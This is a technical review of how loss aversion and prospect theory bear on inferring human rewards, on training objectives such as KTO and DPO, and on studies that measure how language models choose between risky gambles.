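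In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between parameters. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 per dollar differ by only 0.02, yet a person with the first wants to gain money and a person with the second wants to lose it. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and do not establish when strong log-concavity holds.

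These objections are sound, but the two groups also study different situations. Hong and colleagues limit the reward function to a few parameters and average over the situations a person encounters. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward function in the permitted set, and acknowledge that some of their negative results can disappear if that set is small enough. A developer who estimates only one or two numbers has more reason for optimism than one who lets a large neural network learn any reward function that fits.

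An algorithm can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that this error is catastrophic in some cases. It could easily happen with the coin flips. If a person believes a flip is the first of 100 and the assistant believes it is the only one, the assistant will misinterpret the person's choice whether they accept or refuse.

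For some biases, even a correct model of the bias is not enough to infer what people value. Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but a month later they prefer 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow. Ordinary discounting cannot produce this reversal. It can arise under hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that such people's behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the best policy for them. Chan and colleagues had found that hyperbolic discounting could make rewards easier to infer, but their algorithm chose among only 64 reward functions.

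### Prospect-theory users and real participants

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) put cumulative prospect theory directly into a reward-inference algorithm in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*. Their simulated robot moves among pedestrians using actions such as slowing down, stopping or turning. For each action in each scene, they simulated 50 possible results and recorded five features, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions, and the algorithms used these comparisons to estimate how much weight the users gave to each feature.

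Some users maximised expected utility, while others followed prospect theory with either the 1992 median parameters or stronger settings, including a λ of 3. One algorithm assumed expected utility, and another estimated the prospect-theory parameters along with the rewards. Each algorithm made better choices when its assumptions matched the users. The expected-utility algorithm stayed clearly worse for prospect-theory users even as it received more comparisons. The prospect-theory algorithm's extra parameters only slowed its learning when users maximised expected utility.

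The wrong assumption about how people choose can mislead a robot. Suppose a collision is the user's only loss and happens in one of the 50 simulated runs. Under the weighting formula that Tung and colleagues use, with the 1992 parameter for losses, a 2% chance counts as about 7.7%. Multiplying that by a λ of 2.25 gives the collision almost nine times the influence on her choice that its probability alone would justify. An expected-utility algorithm would overestimate her dislike of collisions by the same factor. But a 50% chance of a collision counts as only 46%, so its influence would be only about double what the probability justifies. A reward function learned from rare collisions would therefore mispredict her choices about likely ones.

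Tung and colleagues suggest that their algorithm can separate what users value from how they treat risk. The evidence is indirect, because they scored each algorithm on how well its choices matched those of a simulated user, whose choices reflect her loss aversion. An algorithm could score well while misjudging how much of her behaviour comes from her values and how much from her attitude to risk. They also gave the algorithm the general formula that the simulated users follow, and they leave tests with real people to future work.

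Several of the same researchers did recruit real participants for *CRED* (2026), which tests a method of choosing informative comparisons. In each task, participants saw six pairs of robot movements and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The researchers needed to know participants' goals to measure accuracy, so they supplied those goals in the instructions. In the navigation task, for instance, they told participants that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy. The study therefore shows how well an algorithm recovers goals that people have just been given, but not whether it can recover people's own values or distinguish these from loss aversion.

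*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a small study in which eight people rated the movements of simulated robots. Unlike simulated raters, they often gave different ratings to movements that earned similar rewards in the simulation. The paper takes this as a sign that people care about things the programmed reward leaves out. That may be true, but careless or inconsistent rating would produce a similar pattern, and eight people are too few to settle it. The result does show that simulated ratings are an easier test for an algorithm than ratings from people.

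Some recent work tries to learn more from people's behaviour by changing what they experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether a user's bias is identifiable from behaviour, and adapts techniques for corrupting an algorithm's rewards to diagnose that bias. An intervention can distinguish between biases that predict different responses to it, as the offer of 100 coin flips distinguishes between two ways of counting losses. It cannot overcome the impossibility result, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

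People's biases can also change while an algorithm is collecting data on their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling people's errors assume a fixed policy, and studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. This matters for loss aversion if traders become more willing to part with their goods as they gain experience, as the sports-card experiments suggest. An algorithm that averaged a trader's first and tenth years would then estimate a level of reluctance that was wrong for both.

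All these methods assume that the person has a reward function to find. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic on preferences that people form only when asked about them. If a person first decides how much she minds losing 100 dollars when an assistant offers her the coin flip, the wording of the offer may affect her answer. The assistant could record that answer accurately and still get a different one the next day by describing the same flip in other words.

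## Training language models with loss-averse objectives

Most developers who train language models on human comparisons do not model the biases of the people who make the comparisons. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University and the company Contextual AI instead built a version of prospect theory's value function into the training objective. Their method often produced better models than the standard method, but it generally worked best without loss aversion.

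### One score per answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. For a prompt x, this starting model gives each possible answer y a probability, written π_ref(y|x). Once developers have fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model r(x, y) to people's comparisons, they train the language model, now written π_θ, to maximise

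$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its starting version, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without this term, the model might get high scores for ungrammatical text.

The score r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the answer. In the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer therefore has the same value to an annotator whether she sees it beside an excellent answer or a terrible one, and whether she reads it first or second. This assumption is wrong if annotators judge answers relative to a reference point.

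In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. The policy π\* that maximises the expression above satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so Z(x) cancels. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons and use the logarithm of the probability ratio as the score. This method is direct preference optimization, or DPO.

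### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from the same ratio, which they call the implied reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, not comparisons between answers. If training doubles an answer's probability, the answer's implied reward is ln 2, or about 0.69.

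The next ingredient is a reference point, for which they use the average implied reward of the answers the current model would write:

$$z_0=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

An answer counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability by more than this average. Generating new answers to calculate the average would be slow, so KTO estimates it. It pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the result is negative.

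The value function comes next. The 1992 formula raises gains and losses to the power 0.88, which made training numerically unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), an S-shaped curve that also flattens in both directions away from the reference point:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta-z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

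Training raises the average of v over the labelled answers. The parameter β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Two weights replace λ: λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones.

This substitution changes what loss aversion means. In prospect theory, λ applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO's weights depend on the annotator's label. The two approaches agree only if every answer labeled good lies above the reference point and every answer labeled bad lies below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume this holds by the end of training but acknowledge it may not earlier. They also set both weights to 1 by default, which removes loss aversion.

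### One update in numbers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives each a 50% chance, and partway through training the model gives A 60% and B 40%. A's implied reward is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182, and B's is ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223. The reference point is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.020, so A's reward is 0.162 above it.

An annotator now marks A as good. With β and both weights at 1, A's value is σ(0.162) = 0.540, and the curve's slope there is 0.540 × 0.460 = 0.248. Training can adjust only the log-odds of A over B, which start at log(60/40) = 0.405. A small increase in the log-odds raises the logarithm of A's probability by 0.4 times as much. KTO holds the reference point fixed during an update, so a step of size 1 adds 0.248 × 0.4 = 0.099 to the log-odds. This raises A's probability from 60% to 62.4%.

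If the annotator marks A as bad instead, the same step lowers A's probability to 57.6%. With λ_U set to 2.25, the usual estimate of human loss aversion, the step lowers it to 54.5%. A loss-averse objective therefore changes the model more in response to bad labels than to good ones.

Because the curve flattens, answers far from the reference point have less influence on training. With β at its usual value of 0.1, an answer whose implied reward is 50 above or below that point has about 1/38 as much influence as one at the reference point. KTO therefore largely ignores good answers that the model has already learned and those that have become very unlikely under the model. Some of these unlikely answers may be mislabelled. DPO, by contrast, pushes most strongly on the comparisons that the model gets most wrong.

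### Comparisons with direct preference optimization

Before testing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four existing methods on models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 judge each model's answers against the dataset answers normally used for fine-tuning. DPO and a simplified version of PPO, then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose, matched or beat the other two methods at every size, but the differences were statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters.

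The simplified PPO gave every preferred answer +1 and every rejected answer −1 instead of using a reward model. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, though it was sensitive to its settings. Its success suggested that good training might not require detailed scores.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call DPO and PPO "human-aware losses", meaning objectives that apply a non-decreasing function to the difference between an answer's implied reward and a reference point. That function can be a straight line, so a human-aware loss is not necessarily loss averse.

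DPO's curve, log σ(z), has been described as loss averse. A fall of 2 from the reference point lowers the value about 2.5 times as much as a rise of 2 raises it, but for changes of 0.1 the ratio is only 1.05. With the 1992 prospect theory formula and a λ of 2.25, the ratio would be 2.25 in both cases. DPO's curve has no kink at the reference point, so its asymmetry comes from smooth curvature, as it does in logarithmic utility.

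KTO did about as well as DPO at every model size when both followed the usual fine-tuning stage. Without that stage, KTO did significantly better on two of the three Llama models. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. Human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to those in the dataset 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgements only about two-thirds of the time.

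These results are from 2024, and KTO is now mainly useful where feedback comes as good or bad labels. *Step-KTO* (2025) extends KTO to the individual steps of mathematical solutions, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it for programming. *SLIME* (2026) describes KTO's ability to handle very unequal numbers of good and bad examples as a strength.

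The main comparison is now between offline and online training. DPO and KTO are normally trained offline, on a fixed dataset. In online training, the model repeatedly writes new answers, receives scores for them and learns from those scores. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) reports that recent research agrees that online methods can reach better results, though they need more computing power and are less stable.

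### Which parts of the objective help

Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed parts of KTO one at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, and tested it on GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
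| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO with equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with DPO's curve, log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad answers weighted twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good answers weighted twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Weighting bad answers twice as much as good ones, which is close to the λ of about 2 in typical experiments with people, lowered both scores. The opposite weighting also lowered them. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results by giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, after allowing for the number of each. They suggest that producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, and that the reverse may hold for tasks such as preventing toxic text.

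The reference point helped a little, and the S-shaped curve helped more. Prospect theory's value curve is also S-shaped, but the shape may have helped for two reasons that don't require annotators to have an S-shaped value function. First, statisticians use similarly flattening curves to stop a few extreme or mislabelled examples from dominating an estimate. Second, with a straight line, training never stops pushing down the probability of bad answers, which may be why the straight-line version nearly failed on BIG-Bench Hard.

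One of the reasons Ethayarajh and colleagues give for KTO's success also assumes equal weights. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and 60% of annotators prefer A. With β at 0.1, DPO will still end up favouring B if the starting model gave B more than about 58 times the probability of A. They prove that a KTO update always shifts probability towards A when the weights are equal.

If λ_U is 2.25 and λ_D is 1, the first update would make A less likely whenever the starting model gave it less than a 24% chance. The 40% of labels that mark A as bad would outweigh the 60% that mark it as good, because 0.4 × 2.25 is 0.9, which is more than 0.6. So in this example, loss aversion removes the protection for the majority's choice.

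### Adding probability weighting

KTO leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of a language model's probabilities. Liu and colleagues argue that people still form an impression of what a model is likely to write, and that this impression exaggerates extreme outcomes. For an outcome with a very small probability p, the 1992 weighting formula gives roughly p^γ. With γ at 0.61, a one-in-a-million chance would count as about one in 4,600.

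They could not measure such impressions over the huge number of texts a model can write, so they assume the distortion has the same shape as it does for money. On this assumption, they suggest that online training works well because a model's recent answers resemble what people expect it to produce. Offline training might then do as well if it used its data in a way that imitates human perception. They propose two changes to objectives such as DPO and KTO.

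- **Syncing.** Every few steps, the reference model takes on the weights that the language model had one step earlier.
- **Clipping.** For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the objective limits the ratio of the two models' probabilities to between 0.22 and 4.48.

Liu and colleagues tested these changes on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4.1 to judge the trained model's answers against those of a leading model. Models given ordinary online training won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as those trained offline, but offline training with both changes matched online training. For GRPO, an online method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, the modified offline version trained more than six times faster than the online version.

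The changes were also tested on a smaller model trained on mathematics. Generating new answers 64 times less often normally made the results worse, but with the changes the model reached 59.3% accuracy, the same as with frequent generation. The method still needs suitable data, because training on answers that the starting model was very unlikely to produce gave significantly worse results.

Most of the improvement came from syncing, which moves the reference point as the model changes, rather than from probability weighting. Without syncing, the modified method did no better than ordinary offline training. Clipping was needed to close the rest of the gap.

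The link between clipping and human perception is also loose. Liu and colleagues derive a rule that rejects tokens at random, where the amount of randomness depends on γ. They then generalize the rule by adding a second parameter, and prove that it produces the fixed limits in PPO and GRPO when both parameters grow without limit and the randomness disappears. The human γ lies between 0 and 1, so no realistic value produces the fixed limits. Researchers introduced clipping to keep training stable, and that is enough to explain why it helps.

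### Whether annotators are loss averse

Several results for these objectives come from labels or scores that people did not supply, although the objectives should help most with human labels if they work by matching annotators' psychology. KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K came from training on UltraFeedback, whose feedback is synthetic. In Humanline's test of general instructions, a reward model scored the answers. *Step-KTO* labels a solution by checking its final answer against the correct one. A program that compares two numbers cannot be loss averse, though a language model that supplies feedback might reproduce some human biases from the writing it was trained on.

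Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human utility seems irrelevant to whether a mathematical answer is correct. They suggest that perceptual biases may still help because the reasoning is written in human language. A simpler explanation is that both changes make training more stable or efficient, regardless of where the labels come from.

The objective is also hard to read as a description of annotators, because KTO measures gains and losses in the logarithms of a model's probabilities, which annotators do not see. A person who rates an answer may compare it with the previous answer, with what she expected or with what she could have written herself. None of these is the average that KTO uses. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

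Researchers could test directly whether annotators use the previous answer as a reference point by showing them the same answer after either a better or a worse one. If annotators do this, they should rate the answer lower after the better one. To measure loss aversion, researchers would also have to check whether a fall in quality changes ratings more than a rise that is equally large by some independent standard. Neither KTO nor Humanline is based on such a measurement.

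There is better evidence that wording affects annotators. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness. Assertiveness changed how many factual errors annotators thought they saw. This resembles a framing effect, but annotators could also be using confidence as a clue to accuracy when checking facts takes too long. The result does not show that they weigh losses more than gains.

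### Regret as a model of preferences

Other researchers keep the idea that people compare outcomes with an alternative but drop loss aversion. In 2022, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people who compare two pieces of behaviour judge them by regret, which is how far each falls short of the best available behaviour. The standard model instead assumes that people judge each piece by its total reward.

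Suppose a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per step, gains 10 on arrival and is 6 steps from its destination. One clip shows it moving three steps closer, and another shows it moving three steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −3, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each half the time. After the first clip, the vehicle can still finish with 4 points, the best possible total, so the clip has no regret. After the second, it can finish with at most −2, so the regret is 6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with regret in place of reward, people would choose the first clip 99.8% of the time.

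Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips from a simple game and found that regret predicted their choices better than total reward did. Reward functions learned with the regret model were also better. Regret uses the best possible behaviour as its reference point. Nothing can exceed that point, so the model contains only losses and needs no loss-aversion coefficient λ.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to partial solutions to reasoning problems. They argue that a reader judges an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue and what its author could have done instead. Their method defines the regret of a step o, taken after the text s, as

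$$\text{regret}=V^{\pi^*}(s)-Q^{\mu}(s,o)$$

The first term is the value of continuing optimally from s. The second is the value of taking step o and then continuing as μ, the model that wrote the solution, would. A correct step can therefore have high regret if μ usually makes mistakes afterwards.

Kim and colleagues report consistent improvements on mathematical problems and human preference data. They base their claim that people think this way on earlier psychological research, not on measurements of annotators. They also note that many systems label reasoning steps automatically by having a model continue from each step and recording how often it reaches the right answer. These labels depend on future steps by design, so a method could fit the labels better without describing how people judge text.

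### Limited attention

An annotator may also miss the difference between two answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this by multiplying the true difference in value by the attention the annotator gives it:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\eta+a\,\big(R(A)-R(B)\big)$$

Here R is how good she would judge each answer to be after careful thought, and a is her attention. The term η covers tendencies unrelated to that judgement, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or the better-formatted one.

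Suppose A is better than B by 2, and η is zero. An annotator whose attention is 1 chooses A 88% of the time, but one whose attention is 0.1 chooses it only 55% of the time. An annotator whose attention is 1 would also choose A 55% of the time if it were better by just 0.2. A Bradley–Terry model would give the same small estimate of the difference in quality in both 55% cases, even if the inattentive annotators had mostly missed a dangerous error. More labels of the same kind would not show whether the difference was small or attention was low, because choices depend only on the product of attention and value. Even if a developer knew how attentive the annotators were, she would need about 100 times as many labels to detect the same difference if attention fell to a tenth.

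Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst. B and C are almost identical except for an obvious mistake in C, so people prefer B to C 75% of the time. A is long and hard to compare with either, so people prefer it to B only 52% of the time and to C only 55%. The majority is right in every comparison. But if each pair receives equally many votes, Bradley–Terry ranks the answers by their total share of wins. B's total is 1.23 and A's is 1.07, so B ranks first.

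These percentages cannot come from a single score per answer. If A beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C about 76% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found more of it than chance would produce.

This inconsistency is evidence against a single score, but not necessarily for limited attention, because voters with different tastes or different questions could produce it even if they read everything carefully. Xing also examined a perceptual task with recorded response times and eye movements. Some people's choices depended about six times as strongly on the true difference as others' did, and where people looked shifted their choices separately from that difference. The task is a useful check on the model, but judging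 images or quantities is much simpler than judging a long answer.

Some habits don't make annotators' choices inconsistent. If annotators always favour concise answers by the same amount, for example, a reward model can fit their choices perfectly and count conciseness as part of an answer's value.

### Training annotators to fit the model

Developers could also keep the model of the annotator simple and change how annotators choose. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways to do this: showing people the quantities that a preference model uses, such as the total reward or regret of each clip, training people to follow a particular preference model, and changing the wording of the question. All three significantly affected how closely people's choices matched the intended model.

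The researchers aimed to change how people express preferences without changing what they value. This is easier to check in a game where the researchers set the rewards than in a conversation about medical treatment or a family dispute. Showing people the regret of each option also requires someone to calculate it, which is impossible if the developer is still trying to learn the reward function. Changing the question avoids that problem. For example, a developer could ask which answer shows better decisions instead of which has the better result.

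Training annotators to be less loss-averse could remove either a mistake or a value from their labels. An annotator may mark an answer down heavily because it is slightly worse than the one she has just read. Asking her to judge each answer on its own could reduce that effect. But she may also give a harmful answer more weight than an equally helpful one because she thinks preventing harm is more important. If the developer trained her to weigh them equally, her labels would fit the simpler model better but would no longer reflect that belief.

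## Tests of how language models themselves choose under risk

To learn how a language model chooses, researchers ask it the kinds of questions that economists ask people and fit a function to its answers. They test the finished model because we can infer little about its choices from a training objective such as KTO. Most of the models in these tests are general-purpose assistants, unlike Centaur, which its developers trained to imitate people.

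Researchers use two main designs. In the first, a model makes thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes, and researchers test whether the choices are consistent by checking how well a single utility function reproduces them. In the second, the model chooses between gambles or puts a price on them, and researchers estimate the parameters of prospect theory. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) adds that, in both designs, a fitted function has to predict the model's choices well before anyone reads it as a description of the model's attitude to risk.

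### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used the first design on 23 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each prompt showed a model two of these descriptions and required it to answer A or B. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. The descriptions form 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones.

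They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here d is the scaled difference between the two averages, and Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, turns d into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the formula gives a 76% chance of choosing the outcome with the higher average. The formula resembles Bradley–Terry, except that choices can be noisier for some outcomes than for others.

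Larger models were more consistent. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of triples, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

The absence of cycles supports only transitivity. To test the expected-utility formula, Mazeika and colleagues also had the models compare lotteries, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. They compared the utility a model gave each lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, and the gap was smaller in more capable models. The same was true for uncertain events, such as elections, where the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. These results suggest that more capable models distort probabilities less. They are not evidence against loss aversion, because a loss-averse agent can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern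 axioms if outcomes are defined as gains and losses.

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore help predict answers even when the model isn't given two options to choose between, though the models still often named something else.

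### Changes of order and wording

Some models gave the same letter even when the two options swapped places. When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt does not allow a tie. They average the results from the two orders, so a model that always answers A counts as choosing each option half the time, and they point out that utility functions then fit much better.

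The better fit is weak evidence for their interpretation. Suppose a model slightly prefers x to y but has a stronger habit of answering A. It will answer A in both orders, and the average will hide its preference. Averaging over the two orders removes the habit whatever its cause, so the fit should improve whether or not the model is indifferent. Allowing the model to answer "no preference" would test for indifference more directly.

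They also tested whether wording affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options, rephrasing the question and placing it after pages of software code. The utilities stayed highly correlated. However, these checks do not test for framing effects of the kind Tversky and Kahneman found, because none of them describes the same outcome once as a gain and once as a loss. Even with a high correlation across very different outcomes, preferences between outcomes of similar value could still reverse.

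Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U = a ln N + b to a model's utility for N units of something, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the curve is logarithmic, small errors in the utilities can change such exchange rates substantially. If a is 1 for both countries, reducing the difference between the two values of b from 2.3 to 1.6 halves the rate from 10 to 5.

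### Reasoning models and conversational models

The first studies of how language models choose between gambles looked for human biases. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, set out an early method for estimating a model's risk preference, loss aversion and probability weighting together. Hartley and colleagues (2025), reviewing earlier studies in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, note that GPT-3 showed several of the biases described by prospect theory and that later models showed them less. In their own tests, GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral, meaning it valued gambles at about their average payoff.

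Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that a model's choices depend heavily on whether its developers trained it to reason. They gave the same three pairs of gambles to 360 people in the United States and to 20 models, some of them intermediate versions from training.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
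| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the payoffs were losses. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like an expected-value maximiser, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5, and the order of the options strongly affected their choices.

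Neither group closely resembled people. Of these models, Claude Haiku had the highest correlation with the human participants, at 0.42. The participants' correlation with the expected-value maximiser was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

Tests of open models gave some evidence about the cause. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, and the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models. In the Olmo 3 family, which has published versions from several stages of training, the reasoning and conversational versions already differed in this way after supervised fine-tuning. Neither DPO nor later reinforcement learning changed the pattern systematically.

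The reasoning models may simply calculate both averages and pick the larger. If so, their choices show how they solve a short arithmetic problem, and they might choose differently when there is nothing to calculate. Most conversational models moved closer to expected value when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, but often moved away again when it asked for a mathematical one, which fits this account less well. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training may respond to such a request with more words but no better reasoning.

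### Gains, losses and scenarios

Ge and colleagues also report that conversational models are highly sensitive to "framing". Their measure compares how often a model picks option A when the payoffs are gains with how often it picks option B when they are losses. An expected-value maximiser always switches and so gets a perfect score. But winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so this is not a framing effect like the one in the disease problem.

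The measure also does not separate utility theory from prospect theory. With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory predicts that a person will take the certain gain of 3,500 but gamble to avoid the certain loss, and this switch counts as consistent. A very cautious expected-utility maximiser might take the certain option both times and count as inconsistent. Prospect theory would therefore predict fairly good scores for people, though Ge and colleagues were surprised that people scored better than conversational models. The models' low scores mean that their choices over gains and losses do not mirror each other, which could have many causes besides loss aversion.

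Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, varied the wording more directly. He gave five models risky decisions set in a range of scenarios, then presented the same decisions as pure mathematics. He found that the models' choices depended on the meaning of the scenario and how the options were described, as well as on whether outcomes were gains or losses. He suggests that models acquire these habits from human language. If so, a parameter estimated from gambles without a story may not apply to the same odds in a story about a war or a business.

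### Described and sampled outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience instead of reading the odds. Ge and colleagues tested whether models do too by replacing the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The conversational models became much less like the expected-value maximiser and somewhat more like people. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, while most of the smaller open reasoning models changed a lot. The human participants, by contrast, came closer to maximising expected value.

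A list of past payoffs can mislead even a perfect reasoner. A prize with a 10% chance is missing from about 12% of lists of 20. In the first pair of gambles, where the averages are 33 and 32.64, a list of either length would make the worse option look better almost half the time. A model that chooses differently in the two formats is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. The contrast between GPT-5.1 and the conversational models is more informative, because they all read lists generated in the same way.

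### Estimates of loss aversion

Estimating λ requires gambles with both a possible gain and a possible loss. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) presented 56 gambles, some of this kind, to Qwen-2.5-32B 100 times each. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) had two small models take the roles of 400 invented investors. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested nine chat models in June 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

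| Who chose | Estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 1.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, told that it was "Joseph" or "Kelly" | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-8B playing investors | about 0.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B playing investors | about 1.03 |
| Nine chat models, June 2026 | 0.88 to 1.59 |
| People (2024 meta-analysis) | 1.96 on average |

All the estimates for models are below the human average, and several are below 1, which would mean that gains weigh more than losses. But λ is as hard to interpret on its own for models as it is for people. Corazzini and colleagues take a λ of 1.54 to mean that Qwen needs a gain about 1.5 times the size of a loss to offset it. They also estimated exponents of 1.062 for gains and 0.932 for losses. With these exponents and the fitted probability weights, a 50% chance of winning about 83 offsets a 50% chance of losing 100. Across the payoffs they tested, from 20 to 200, the fitted function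 shows no loss aversion in the ordinary sense.

Giving the model a named identity, whether male or female, cut λ by about half, a surprisingly large effect. Corazzini and colleagues wanted to know whether the two identities would lead to different choices, but the estimates for them were almost identical. These estimates imply that Qwen would accept an even chance of losing 100 or winning about 10, which is hard to believe, and the formula fitted its choices involving losses less well than those over gains.

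The two smaller models described investors' attitudes to risk differently but made similar choices between gambles for them. When Liu, Yang and Tam asked for each investor's attitude to risk, Llama-3-8B labelled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk-averse. When it chose gambles for them, its λ was 0.49 for women and 0.52 for men. The gamble prompt stated the average payoff, which may have encouraged the models to use that number and ignore the investor.

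### Why prospect theory can fit without loss aversion

Marks and Vollberg compared five accounts of their models' choices: expected value, expected utility, two versions of prospect theory, and a version based on how the model said each outcome would feel. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models. (None of the five fitted the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick, well.)

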